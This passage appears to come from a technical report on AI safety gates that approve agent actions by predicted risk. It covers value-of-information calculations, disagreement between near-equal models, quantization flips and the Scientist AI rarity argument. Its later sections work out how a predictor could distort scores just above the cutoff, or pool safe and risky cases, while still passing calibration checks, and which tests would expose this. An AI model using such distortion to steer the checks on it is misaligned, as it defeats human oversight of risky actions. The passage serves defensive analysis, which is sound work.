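Rare events can make the estimate misleading. Only 13% of the test patients had predicted risks below a 1% threshold, and none of them died. Resampling cannot produce a death in a group that had none, so the method treats these patients as certain to survive. The EVPI at this threshold actually rose when the sample grew from 250 to 500 patients. A gate tested on few harmful actions could similarly have an EVPI close to zero because the data contain too little evidence of harm.

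A prior can reduce this problem, but it can also change the answer. The 2024 calculation used another 500-patient test set with the same death rate as in the 2022 study, 8.6%. Its flat priors in effect added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data behind each estimated rate. One imaginary missed death alone cut the model's expected advantage over treating everyone from 0.0020 to about 0.0002. With the two policies almost tied, the EVPI was 0.00125, two and a half times the earlier figure.

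### The value of a further sample

Perfect information is usually out of reach, so a designer also needs the expected value of sample information, the gain from collecting a particular amount of extra data. For a test of an existing model, Sadatsafavi and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Draw a possible truth about the population from what is known now.
2. Simulate a new sample from that population and combine it with the existing data.
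3. Choose the policy that looks best in the combined data, and record its net benefit under the truth drawn in step 1.
4. Repeat many times, average the results and subtract the expected net benefit of the best choice now.

Step 3 allows for the chance that the new sample will be misleading. At the 2% threshold, testing 1,000 more patients was worth 0.00101 per decision, about four fifths of the EVPI. Beyond 4,000 patients, further data added little.

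*Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development* (Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2024) applies the same idea to data for fitting a model. With a starting sample of 1,000 GUSTO-I patients and a threshold of 1%, perfect knowledge of the correct model would have been worth 89 true positives a year across the United States. Adding 1,000 patients would have been worth 39, and adding 16,000 would have been worth 82.

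These figures fit the earlier result that regret grows with the square of the error when cases are evenly spread around the threshold. The typical squared error from limited data is inversely proportional to the sample size, so doubling the sample should recover about half of the possible gain, and increasing it 17-fold should recover about 94%. The study's figures are 44% and 92%.

A standard sample-size formula based on statistical accuracy gave a total of 2,013 patients. The value of additional data was still rising steeply at that size, but the remaining gain was a few dozen true positives a year across a whole country, so whether to collect more would depend on the cost.

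### When a little information is worth nothing

In 1984, Radner and Stiglitz showed that the first small amount of information can have a marginal value of zero. If more information would eventually be useful, the value of information must then rise at an increasing rate over some range. Someone who pays a fixed price per unit should therefore buy either none or a substantial amount.

Suppose an action at the gate has p = 0.008, and a check would raise or lower p by ε with equal probability. The gate would allow the action without the check, so the check helps only if it raises p above 0.01. Its value is 50 × (ε − 0.002) units when ε is greater than 0.002, and zero otherwise. For example, the check is worth 0.05 units when ε = 0.003 and 0.1 units when ε = 0.004.

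Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain the two main conditions under which a small amount of information has no first-order effect on the payoff. The probability of each signal must change smoothly as the amount of information increases from zero, and the best action after any signal must stay close to the one chosen without information. Slightly changing the signals' probabilities then makes little difference to the payoff, because the decision-maker would do almost the same thing after each signal.

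One important exception is when p is exactly at the threshold. Even a tiny change then breaks the tie, and a check that moves p by ε is worth 50ε units. Another is a signal that is rare but decisive, such as a scanner that detects a fraction θ of harmful actions and never flags a harmless one. For an action with p = 0.008, the scanner is worth 0.008 × 99 × θ = 0.792θ units, so detecting the first 1% of harmful actions is worth as much as detecting any other 1%.

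De Lara and Gossner show how the result depends on the signal and the decision. The table gives the marginal value of the initial moments of observation.

| Decision-maker's position | Continuous noisy measurement | Waiting for a rare, informative event |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly prefers one action | Zero | Positive only if one event could change the action |
| Indifferent between two actions | Infinite | Positive and finite |
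| Adjusts the action smoothly as beliefs change | Positive and finite | Positive and finite |

Insurance is an example of the smooth case. Someone far from buying a policy gains nothing from slightly better information about the risk. Someone who already has a policy can use that information to adjust the amount of cover, but the gain is only proportional to ε².

De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, give a condition under which the first small amount of information has zero marginal value for every decision-maker, whatever their preferences. The condition is that the expected change in beliefs becomes negligible relative to the amount of information as that amount approaches zero. If it doesn't hold, the marginal value is nonzero for some decision.

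The result also depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far beliefs are expected to move, for example by the expected fall in entropy. If the decision-maker gets the most useful information of each amount, the first unit always has positive value and later units are never worth more than earlier ones. With the least useful information of each amount, the first unit is almost always worthless.

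When p is far from a gate's threshold, a check that occasionally gives a strong result is better than one that always moves p slightly.

Slightly informative checks can still be worthwhile across many actions, because some of the actions will be close to the threshold. In the running example, a check that moves every p up or down by 0.001 is worth 2.5 units a day, and all of that value comes from the 100 actions within 0.001 of the threshold. Checking all 10,000 actions is worthwhile only if each check costs less than 0.00025 units. If the predictor can identify those 100 actions, checking only them is worthwhile at up to 0.025 units each.

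### Random errors and systematic shifts

The value of better predictions also depends on whether the errors are random or all in the same direction. In the running example, an error of e flips 50,000 × |e| actions a day, with an average regret of 50 × |e| units. If the errors don't depend on p and rarely exceed 0.005, the total daily regret is

2,500,000 × (m² + s²),

where m is the average error and s is the standard deviation. A systematic shift and a random error of the same typical size therefore cause the same average regret, but their other effects are very different. The table assumes that the random errors follow a normal distribution.

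| Daily effect | Every prediction 0.001 too low | Random errors with standard deviation 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 2.5 units | 2.5 units |
| Actions wrongly allowed | 50 | 20 |
| Actions wrongly refused | 0 | 20 |
| Additional harms | 0.525 | 0.025 |

The shift causes 21 times as many additional harms. Its regret is no larger because it also avoids about 49 needless refusals a day.

Random errors and a shift also need different remedies. Averaging four predictions with independent random errors cuts the regret from those errors to about 0.6 units a day, but doesn't correct a shift that all four share. Lowering the cutoff to 0.009 removes all the regret from the shift, but a designer first has to discover the shift, which requires outcomes from the population where the gate will operate.

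Suppose a predictor has both a shift of −0.002 and random errors with a standard deviation of 0.001. The shift accounts for 10 of the 12.5 units of daily regret. Collecting more training data from the same source might remove the other 2.5 units but leave the shift unchanged. An EVPI calculated by refitting the model would also leave out the regret caused by the shift. In the testicular cancer study, for example, resampling the Norwegian patients could not have revealed that benign tissue was about half as common in Indiana.

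A shift matters less when a fixed budget determines how many cases to act on. Rapsomaniki and colleagues describe a version of their method that adjusts each model's cutoff so that the same number of people get treatment. If a gate sends the 100 riskiest actions each day to a human reviewer, the reviewer sees the same actions even when every prediction is 0.001 too low, because the ranking stays the same. Random errors still change which actions are reviewed.

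## Comparing near-equal models to see which decisions change

The bootstrap refits used to estimate the EVPI produce hundreds of models that fit the data about equally well. Besides averaging their net benefit, a designer can look at which cases they decide differently:

1. Build several models with almost the same overall score, for example by resampling the data, changing the random seed or compressing the model.
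2. Apply them all to the same cases, with the same threshold t.
3. Count the cases on which their decisions disagree.

The count needs no outcomes, so it can include refused actions and events too rare to measure directly.

When two models disagree about a yes/no decision, exactly one of them differs from the decision based on p. Each disagreement is therefore a flip for one of the models, and

flips by model A + flips by model B = disagreements + 2 × flips that both make.

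The average number of flips across two models is at least half the number of decisions on which they disagree. The number of disagreements doesn't set an upper limit on flips, because both models can make the same wrong decision.

Suppose two predictors for the gate have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.001. Each changes the decision on about 40 actions a day compared with using the true probabilities, and the two disagree on about 56, with 28 in each direction. If the first predictor also understated every risk by 0.001, it would allow about 60 actions that the second refuses and refuse about 10 that the second allows. The difference of 50 is the number of actions in a 0.001-wide range of p near the threshold, so we can infer the size of the shift between the predictors from the two counts, but not which predictor is shifted.

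### Refitting on bootstrap samples

*Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) applies this test to individual patients. Its classification instability index is the share of refitted models that put a patient on the other side of the threshold from the original model. To calculate it, a developer refits the model on at least 200 bootstrap samples the same size as the original data, as for the EVPI, repeating any variable selection or tuning each time. The developer then applies every refitted model to each patient in the original data and counts how many of the decisions for that patient differ from the original model's.

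*Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) uses the GUSTO-I data to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. It compares a model fitted to all the patients with one fitted to a random sample of 500.

| | All patients | Random subset |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40,830 | 500 |
| Deaths | 2,851 | 35 |
| Average gap between original and refitted predictions | 0.0028 | 0.023 |
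| Largest average gap for any one patient | 0.027 | 0.14 |
| Range of refitted predictions when the original was 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | About 0 to 0.8 |

They then applied a 10% threshold, borrowed from a rule for prescribing statins to people at risk of cardiovascular disease. With the full data, the index was small except for patients whose original prediction was very close to 10%. With data from 500 patients, some patients with an original prediction of 20% had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold under another model.

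This was hard to detect from the overall score. The small-sample model had an AUC of 0.82, slightly higher than the full model's 0.80, and 95% of its refits scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

A high index matters less when the prediction is close to the threshold. A patient with a prediction of 10.1% may have an index near 50% even with a large sample, but a flip there causes little regret. An index of 15% at a prediction of 20% is more worrying. If 20% is the correct risk, each wrong decision has a regret of 0.1 × (a + b). Analysts should therefore plot the index against the prediction, as Riley and Collins do, rather than only average it.

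The modelling method also affects how stable predictions are. Riley and Collins fitted random forests, which average many decision trees, to 752 patients. With the software's default settings, a patient whose original prediction was 0.1 could get anything from 0 to 0.5 from the refitted models. Limiting the depth of the trees reduced the average gap between original and refitted predictions from 0.047 to 0.019. Setting aside 300 of the patients to recalibrate the forest raised the gap to 0.045, mainly because fewer patients were left to fit the forest. Recalibration can therefore make individual decisions less stable when data are scarce.

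An unstable model may still be worth using. In an example with only 300 patients, all the refitted models had a positive net benefit at thresholds up to 0.2, so each was better than treating no one. But the choice of which patients to treat varied much more from model to model.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Bootstrap refits show how much a model depends on its sample. A broader question is how many decisions could change if the designer chose any other model with almost the same score. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define predictive multiplicity as the existence of such competing models with conflicting predictions. They start with a baseline model and consider every model of the same type whose error rate is at most ε higher. They then define two measures:

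- Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competing model disagrees with the baseline.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if a single competing model replaced the baseline.

In one of their examples, four linear classifiers each make 25 errors on the same 100 cases. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. For every case, at least one of the other three disagrees with the baseline, so the ambiguity is 100%.

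Their main experiments used eight US datasets on rearrest and failure to appear in court. They used integer programming to search directly for competing models. To measure ambiguity, they found, for each person, the most accurate linear model that gave that person the opposite prediction. The person counted as ambiguous if that model's error rate was within ε of the baseline's. To measure discrepancy, they searched for the competing model that disagreed with the baseline most often.

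With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the datasets. In one dataset on rearrests, the baseline was wrong 32.7% of the time, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Ambiguity and discrepancy are high there partly because rearrest is hard to predict. Each disagreement is an error for exactly one of the two models, so discrepancy can't exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus ε.

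*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2023) extended the measures to predicted probabilities. In one of its examples, two models make the same decisions at a threshold of one half and have almost the same log loss (0.41 and 0.42) and AUC (0.88 and 0.89), but for one person the first predicts a risk of 9.3% and the second 40%. A doctor who treats patients with a risk above 10% would treat this person using the second model but not the first, so the comparison has to use the threshold that will apply in practice.

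They count a prediction as conflicting if it differs from the baseline's by at least a chosen amount, δ. They force a logistic regression to give one person a higher or lower risk, then measure how much this worsens the overall score. They study seven datasets from medicine, lending and criminal justice. The table gives three of the results for a tolerance of 1% in training loss and a δ of 20 percentage points.

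| Prediction task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

In the apnoea data, almost every patient's risk could change by 20 points under some competing model, but no single model in the search changed more than 1.2% of the predictions by that much. Ambiguity is therefore a poor guide to how many predictions will change when a developer replaces one model with another. It is more useful for finding individual cases where models with nearly equal scores on the data disagree. A change of 20 points may not cross the decision threshold, so someone with a fixed t should count changed decisions instead.

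### Changing only the random seed

Researchers can't search all the models that compete with a large neural network, so they usually retrain the same network with different random seeds. Gomez, Machado and colleagues did this with language models that classify text as toxic or acceptable in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024). They trained one model 40 times and another 20 times, and kept the versions that scored close enough to a published model, which left 35 of the first and 16 of the second. The decision depended on the seed for about 30% of all the texts, 38% of statements about race and 20% of misogynistic or misandrist statements. The versions sometimes disagreed even about texts on which all the human annotators agreed.

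Researchers had designed many of the texts in the datasets to be difficult, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer disagreements. The 30% also counts a text if even one version disagrees, so adding versions can only raise it. At the gate, two predictors with independent errors of 0.001 disagree on about 56 actions a day. Among 35 such predictors, at least one would disagree on about 210 actions, although each would still flip only 40. Anyone reporting ambiguity should also give the number of models and the average disagreement between pairs.

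In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks to classify medical images. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 versions that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which the 50 versions disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

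The ultrasound figure needs some caution because, with only 156 test images, a statistical test could not distinguish versions whose measured accuracy differed by as much as 16 points. Some of those versions may really have been worse, in which case part of the disagreement came from choosing among unequal models.

Lockfisch and colleagues also replaced a network with one almost four times larger. On chest X-rays, accuracy stayed at about 83%, but 5.2% of the images went from stable (all 50 versions agreed) to unstable or the reverse. On breast ultrasound, accuracy rose by 4.4 points and the share of stable images rose by 12.8 points.

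### Compressing a language model

Developers often compress a language model by quantization, which stores its weights with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. The original and compressed models make a useful controlled comparison because they share the same training data and design. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that six quantization methods changed accuracy by no more than 2% on seven standard tests. All but the most precise method still changed many individual answers, up to 13.6% of the total, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The paper calls all these changes "flips", but some are corrections, which this report does not count as flips.

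The changes mostly cancelled out because wrong answers changed more easily than right ones. Dutta and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities of a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the largest Llama 2 model had an average gap of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Enough of the wrong answers became right to replace most of the right answers that were lost.

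*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models with equal accuracy can be right on very different questions. If each model is right 60% of the time, the share of questions that both answer correctly can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. At 20%, one model is right and the other wrong on 80% of the questions.

Newer studies have found the same pattern in other systems. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026), a 4-bit classifier was chosen because it preserved the original's accuracy, but its decisions differed from the original's on 16.7% of new cases. The changes were concentrated near the original's decision boundary. Even a compression method designed to preserve a model's output probabilities, in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), changed about 2% of the model's preferred next tokens (words or parts of words) on a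 typical prompt.

The closest test to a guardrail is in *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026), which quantized eight reward models and three language models that act as judges. Reward models score answers so that developers can train or select from other models. Each system chose the better of two answers, so the decision depended on whether the difference between their scores was above or below zero. Across the reward models, four 4-bit quantization methods changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of 2,985 decisions.

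In the clearest case, accuracy fell from 88.41% to 88.38%, but 119 decisions changed, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right. One judge's accuracy rose by 0.07 percentage points while 6.4% of its decisions changed.

Shewale and colleagues explain the changes with a simple model. Let m be the original difference between the scores, and suppose that quantization adds normal noise with standard deviation σ. The probability that a decision changes is then

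Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A decision one σ from the cutoff has a 16% chance of changing, and one that is two σ away has a 2% chance. In the reward models, 89% to 100% of the changes were within two σ. One method put 25% of decisions in that range for the smallest model and 7% for the largest, which helps explain why small models changed more often.

The formula was less reliable as a forecast. It overestimated the total number of changes for all the reward models and badly underestimated it for one judge, predicting 23.6% when 37.6% of decisions changed. Counting the changes on 200 sample problems predicted the rate on similar problems to within about 1 percentage point, compared with 2.4 for the formula. But on a different kind of problem, the counted rate was off by 3.4 points and the formula by only 0.6 to 1.1.

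The number of cases near the cutoff varies between datasets, so a developer should count changes on the traffic the system will face. In an extreme example from *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), one small decision model was close to a tie on 4% of items from its own family of tasks and 59% of items in public datasets. This gap accounted for much of the difference in how many decisions changed after compression.

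Changes that balance out on a benchmark can also become mostly harmful when someone is trying to fool the model. Shewale and colleagues gave their reward models one correct solution to a mathematics problem and three wrong ones that another model had written to be persuasive. Rounding the smallest model to 4 bits raised the share of problems on which it preferred a wrong solution from 5.9% to 10.5%. Across four small models, the rounding caused 146 harmful changes and 54 helpful ones. Another 4-bit method made a different family of models harder to fool, so the effect has to be measured for each combination of model and method.

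*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports that some compressed models kept acceptable quality scores but became materially worse at refusing harmful requests. Two models with almost equal scores on a general benchmark can therefore differ greatly on the decisions that a safety gate has to make.

How much a changed decision matters also depends on whether it changes the final result. Shewale and colleagues had an original reward model and its compressed version each choose the best of 64 solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems. The two models chose different solutions for half the problems, but the final answers differed on only 4.5%. Some of the different choices came from ties, because even the original model's 16-bit scores took only 32 to 39 distinct values among the 64 solutions.

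A designer can run a similar test on a single model by rewording its inputs. Wordings that describe exactly the same action have the same p, so if the decisions disagree, at least one is a flip. For the action with p = 0.012, if each wording independently gets a prediction of 0.009 or 0.015, both equally likely, five wordings have a 94% chance of producing at least one disagreement. The test works only if the rewording leaves the risk unchanged. Replacing "delete the temporary files" with "delete the files" may change what the agent does.

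### Errors that every model shares

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because models can share an error. Suppose the gate's two predictors keep their independent random errors but both also understate every risk by 0.002. They still disagree on about 56 actions a day, but each now flips about 101 instead of 40, and its daily regret rises from 2.5 to 12.5 units.

Models trained on the same data with the same features can easily share such errors. Lockfisch and colleagues found X-ray images that their networks consistently misclassified. Combining up to ten networks and accepting only unanimous decisions removed many unstable predictions but not these errors. Bootstrap refits have the same weakness, as they did in estimating the EVPI.

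We can sometimes estimate models' error rate from how often they disagree, without observing any outcomes. Lockfisch and colleagues describe the generalization disagreement equality: if the share of models choosing each answer matches how often that answer is correct, two models disagree about as often as one model is wrong, because the outcome behaves like one more model's answer. This doesn't work for a gate with a 1% threshold. Every good predictor should refuse an action with a 5% chance of harm, yet 95% of such actions are harmless, so the models' votes can't match the frequency of harm.

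*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes reducing disagreement between models by correcting outliers in the data, using a validation set to fix local biases, and reconciling pairs of models that disagree. Reconciling pairs can't reveal an error that all the models share, but comparing their predictions with outcomes can, if there are enough outcomes near the decision threshold.

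A set of sampled models can also miss a rare bad one. If one training run in 100 produces a model with a serious fault, there is a 70% chance that none of 35 runs will produce one, and a 13% chance that none of 200 will. On the rearrest data, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17% by direct search, but only 10% and 7% when they fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings.

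The direct search includes models that ordinary training might never produce, so its results overstate how much a routine refit would change decisions. The results are more relevant when someone could deliberately choose among near-equal models, because that person could pick an unusual one.

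## Testing for a predictor that errs where it changes decisions

Someone with a stake in a gate's decisions could choose an unusual model from several with nearly equal scores. Training could also produce one by accident. To guard against either, a designer needs to know how many decisions a predictor could change while passing the checks on its average error.

### How many decisions a small error can change

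A distortion budget is the largest average distortion a predictor can have and still pass the checks applied to it. Suppose the budget at the gate is 0.00004, averaged over all 10,000 daily actions. If the predictor understates every probability by 0.00004, the gate's decision changes only for actions with p between 0.01 and 0.01004. The density there is 5 per unit of probability, so the decision changes for 10,000 × 5 × 0.00004 = 2 actions a day.

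The same budget changes far more decisions if the predictor is exact everywhere except just above the threshold. The gate allows an action whose prediction equals the threshold, so flipping an action with p = 0.0101 takes a distortion of only 0.0001. The cheapest way to flip many actions is to start at the threshold and work upwards, giving each one a prediction of exactly 0.01. If the density is f and the flipped actions have p between t and t + w, then

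- the share of actions that flip is f × w, and
- the average distortion over all actions is f × w²/2, because the flipped actions are on average w/2 above the threshold.

Setting the average distortion equal to the budget ε gives w = √(2ε/f), and therefore

share of flips = √(2εf).

At the gate, w is 0.004 and the share is 0.02, or 200 actions a day. That is 100 times as many as when the predictor spreads the distortion evenly. (The formula works here for budgets up to 0.0000625, at which point w reaches the end of the band.)

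The gate's owner loses much less than you might expect from this number. Each flipped action has a distortion of exactly p − t and a regret of (a + b)(p − t), so the average regret is (a + b) × ε, which is 0.004 units per action, or 40 units a day.

Tightening the budget reduces regret much faster than it reduces flips. A budget 100 times smaller cuts regret from 40 units a day to 0.4, but cuts flips only from 200 to 20. The contractor who earns 5 units per allowed action would then gain 100 units a day from the distortion, down from 1,000. That gain is 250 times the owner's loss, up from 25 times. A budget that makes the owner's loss negligible can therefore leave other people with a strong reason to influence the predictor.

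This distortion is also hard to detect from outcomes. The 200 flipped actions have a score of 0.01 and a harm frequency of 0.012. An evaluator needs about 26,700 labelled actions with this score for that gap to reach three standard errors. Collecting them at 200 a day takes more than four months.

### Influence with no calibration error

A calibrated predictor still causes flips, sometimes many, when it pools cases with different risks. Suppose p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the predictor reports the approval threshold t for every case with p below 2t. The average p among these cases is t, so the predictions are calibrated. If the predictor reported p for every case, the user would approve a share t of all cases. Because ties count as approval, the user instead approves a share 2t, twice as many.

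The approved cases now have an average risk of exactly t, the level at which approving and refusing have the same expected loss. The user therefore does no better than by refusing every case, and gains nothing from telling safe cases from risky ones.

For a single cutoff, calibration requires only that the average p of the allowed actions is no higher than t, so very safe actions can offset dangerous ones. Suppose 5,000 of the gate's actions have p = 0.001 and another 500 have p = 0.10. Together they would cause 5 + 50 = 55 harms, so a score of 0.01 for all 5,500 is calibrated. The gate then allows 500 actions with ten times the acceptable risk, which produces a regret of 4,500 units. The bound of (a + b) × expected calibration error is zero here because it covers only the loss that relabelling the scores could remove.

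Rounding can have the same effect without anyone intending it. In the running example, a predictor that rounds to whole percentages gives all 500 actions with p between 0.005 and 0.015 a score of 0.01. Their average p is also 0.01, so the predictor is calibrated, but the gate wrongly allows 250 of them at a regret of 62.5 units a day.

An overall score barely registers this. Pooling the 500 actions raises the average log loss by about 0.00002 nats per action. Other checks are more sensitive:

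- **The distribution of scores.** A histogram would show 500 actions at a single value. The pile need not be at the cutoff, however. Pooling only the actions between 0.005 and 0.013 gives them a calibrated score of 0.009 and still flips 150.
- **Calibration within groups.** If one kind of action makes up the safer half of the pool and another the riskier half, their harm frequencies are 0.75% and 1.25%. Separating these by three standard errors takes about 7,100 labelled actions of each kind, or four weeks of data. The check fails if the evaluator's groups don't separate safe actions from risky ones.
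- **A second predictor.** Suppose an independently built predictor has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.001. In one day it would refuse about 250 actions that the first allows, and allow none that the first refuses. If the first predictor were exact, there would be about 20 disagreements in each direction.

The evaluator can also use the second predictor to distinguish a general shift from errors concentrated at the cutoff. The evaluator sorts actions by the second predictor's score and plots the average difference between the two predictors' scores. A general shift appears across the whole range, while the 200-flip distortion appears only at scores between about 0.01 and 0.014. The test fails if both predictors make the same error.

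If the predictor receives the cutoff as part of its input, an even simpler test is to score the same action twice, with stated cutoffs of 1% and 2%. The cutoff isn't evidence about whether the action is harmful, so changing it shouldn't change the prediction. This test can't detect a predictor that learned the usual cutoff during training and ignores the stated one.

### Why the user trusts the forecast

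Economists and computer scientists have studied how far a forecaster with its own interests can steer a user who cares about calibration. The answer depends partly on why the user trusts the forecasts.

*Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) opens with the example of Redfin, a US property website that calls a house a "hot home" if it predicts at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks of listing. Guo and Shmaya followed 2,150 of these homes in Cook County, Illinois, in March 2018, and only 53.1% had an accepted offer in time. The gap is far too large to be chance, but it could have arisen either because Redfin exaggerated to attract buyers or because its model fitted this market poorly.

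In the theoretical model, customers are sceptical. They can't see the seller's algorithm, but they know how common good products are and understand the seller's incentives. Miscalibration harms the seller, for example by damaging its reputation, and customers believe a claim only as far as this harm makes it credible.

In one example, a quarter of the products are good. A customer gains 1 from buying a good product and loses 1 from buying a bad one, while the seller earns 1 from any sale. The seller does best by recommending all the good products and an equal number of bad ones, and truthfully saying that each has a 50% chance of being good. Customers buy half of the recommended products when the penalty per unit of miscalibration is 1, and all of them when it is 2. Customers gain nothing on average in either case.

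A heavier penalty for miscalibration therefore makes the seller more believable and increases its sales. Guo and Shmaya prove that the seller's best achievable payoff never falls as the penalty rises, for a broad family of miscalibration measures. A gate with a fixed cutoff is more exposed to distorted scores than these customers are, because it applies the same cutoff even when a score looks self-serving.

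*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) describes a user who knows nothing about the forecaster's method and follows each forecast as long as past forecasts match past frequencies closely enough. If the forecasts fail this check, the user ignores them until the record recovers, which seriously harms the forecaster.

In one example, the true chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Over ten days, a forecaster who announces these numbers has a perfect record, and so does one who blurs them to 60% and 40%. A forecaster who exaggerates them to 100% and 0% fails. Someone who cancels an outdoor event when the forecast chance of rain exceeds 70% would cancel on half of all days with the true forecasts and never with the blurred ones.

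Jain and Perchet prove that blurring of this kind is the only way an informed forecaster can distort its predictions and still pass a long-run calibration check. Such blurring is enough to give the forecaster the full payoff of Bayesian persuasion, a standard model in which the sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. The result assumes that the process behind the events is stable over time. Passing the check doesn't even show that the forecaster knows anything, since Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that an uninformed forecaster can pass it for any sequence of events.

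Learning from outcomes can leave the user worse off. Jain and Perchet consider a user who responds to each forecast with the action that has worked best after that forecast so far. In their example, the forecaster is honest for the first half of the game and then swaps the meanings of its two forecasts. Because the user adapts slowly, the forecaster's average payoff is 2.55 instead of the 2 it could get under the calibration check. A gate that relabels scores using its own history could have the same weakness.

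*Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) models a user who takes every prediction at face value as long as the predictor's expected calibration error stays within a budget, and a designer who knows the true probability in every case. When the user has two actions and the designer always prefers the same one, the designer's best predictor combines the two methods described above. For the gate, this means scoring all the safest actions at exactly t, then giving riskier ones the same score until the error budget runs out.

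The table applies this to 10,000 cases with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, using the gate's threshold and costs and the budget of 0.00004.

| Predictor | Approvals | Flips | Regret (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Understates cases just above t | 189 | 89 | 40 |
| Pools safe and risky cases, with no calibration error | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Does both | 234 | 134 | 90 |

With more than two actions, the designer may want to distort both low and high predictions. Feng and Tang prove that, if the designer's payoff depends only on the prediction, some optimal predictor is too low at the bottom of the scale, too high at the top and calibrated in between. They suggest this could explain why neural networks are miscalibrated. But ordinary overfitting also makes predictions too extreme, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that a designer meant to distort them.

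A smaller budget doesn't always protect the user. In one example, the user's expected payoff is 0 with a budget of zero, falls to −0.25 with a budget of 0.025, and rises to 2.2 with a budget of 0.05. With the largest of these budgets, the designer can stop pooling an event that is certain with uncertain ones, and the user profits from knowing which is which. With any budget above 0.05, the user's expected loss is unlimited.

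*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) replaces full calibration with decision calibration, which at the gate means checking the average score separately for allowed and refused actions. The paper proves that users could gain little by consistently replacing one action with another, which is why they trust the predictions. For a single cutoff, this check lets the predictor influence decisions as much as full calibration does, because both only keep the average p of allowed actions at or below t.

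The sender in their model doesn't need to know the true probabilities. With enough past data, an algorithm can find a predictor that nearly passes the check and gives the sender almost the best payoff available within a chosen class. The sender may also mean well, as in their example of a government agency whose farming forecasts encourage farmers to grow a wider variety of crops.

### The argument that coordinated errors are rare

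In all four models, the forecaster gains from the user's decisions. To keep their Scientist AI Predictor from developing such an interest, Bengio and colleagues require its training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no part of training may reward or select a predictor because of what its answers cause after deployment. A predictor that pools cases with different posteriors also has a higher training loss than the honest posterior, Pₙ.

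Training never quite reaches the minimum loss, and the square-root rule shows that a predictor very close to it can still have considerable influence. The safety argument therefore relies on more than small errors. It concerns harms that require many underestimates of risk that fit together, or a few very large ones, such as a system escaping human oversight through a long series of permitted steps. Most predictors with a given loss make errors unrelated to such a plan. Bengio argues informally in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

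The formal version calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Pₙ supplies the probabilities for this comparison. The argument then sorts predictors into narrow bands by training loss and defines two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
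- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction, in any band and at any step.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The probability of a dangerous predictor is the average fraction of dangerous predictors across the bands, weighted by the chance that training lands in each band. Each fraction is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the probability is too. For example, if at most one random predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training raises this fraction by a factor of at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in 1,000.

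LawZero presents *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal safety case, but its theorem doesn't establish that C_bad or R_shell is small. The theorem assumes that C_bad is finite, and the bound gives no information if the product exceeds 1. Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect a modest C_bad, since training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, but it doesn't prove this, because dangerous predictors might happen to share some feature that training favours. The case for a small R_shell is also informal.

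A further assumption is that the guardrail would be safe with a perfectly honest predictor, which a limit on each action doesn't guarantee. In the running example, an honest gate allows 250 actions a day with p between 0.005 and 0.01. If their outcomes are independent, there is an 85% chance each day that at least one does harm.

The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't need C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches Pₙ. If few cases lie exactly at the cutoff, the guarded system then becomes as safe as one using Pₙ itself.

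### Comparing the argument with the square-root rule

The rarity argument and the square-root rule are compatible. The rule limits how many decisions a distortion of a given size can change, while the rarity argument concerns how often training would produce such a distortion. The 200-flip distortion adds only about 0.000005 nats to the average log loss, so a low loss can't rule it out. Safety depends on how rare such distortions are among predictors with that loss.

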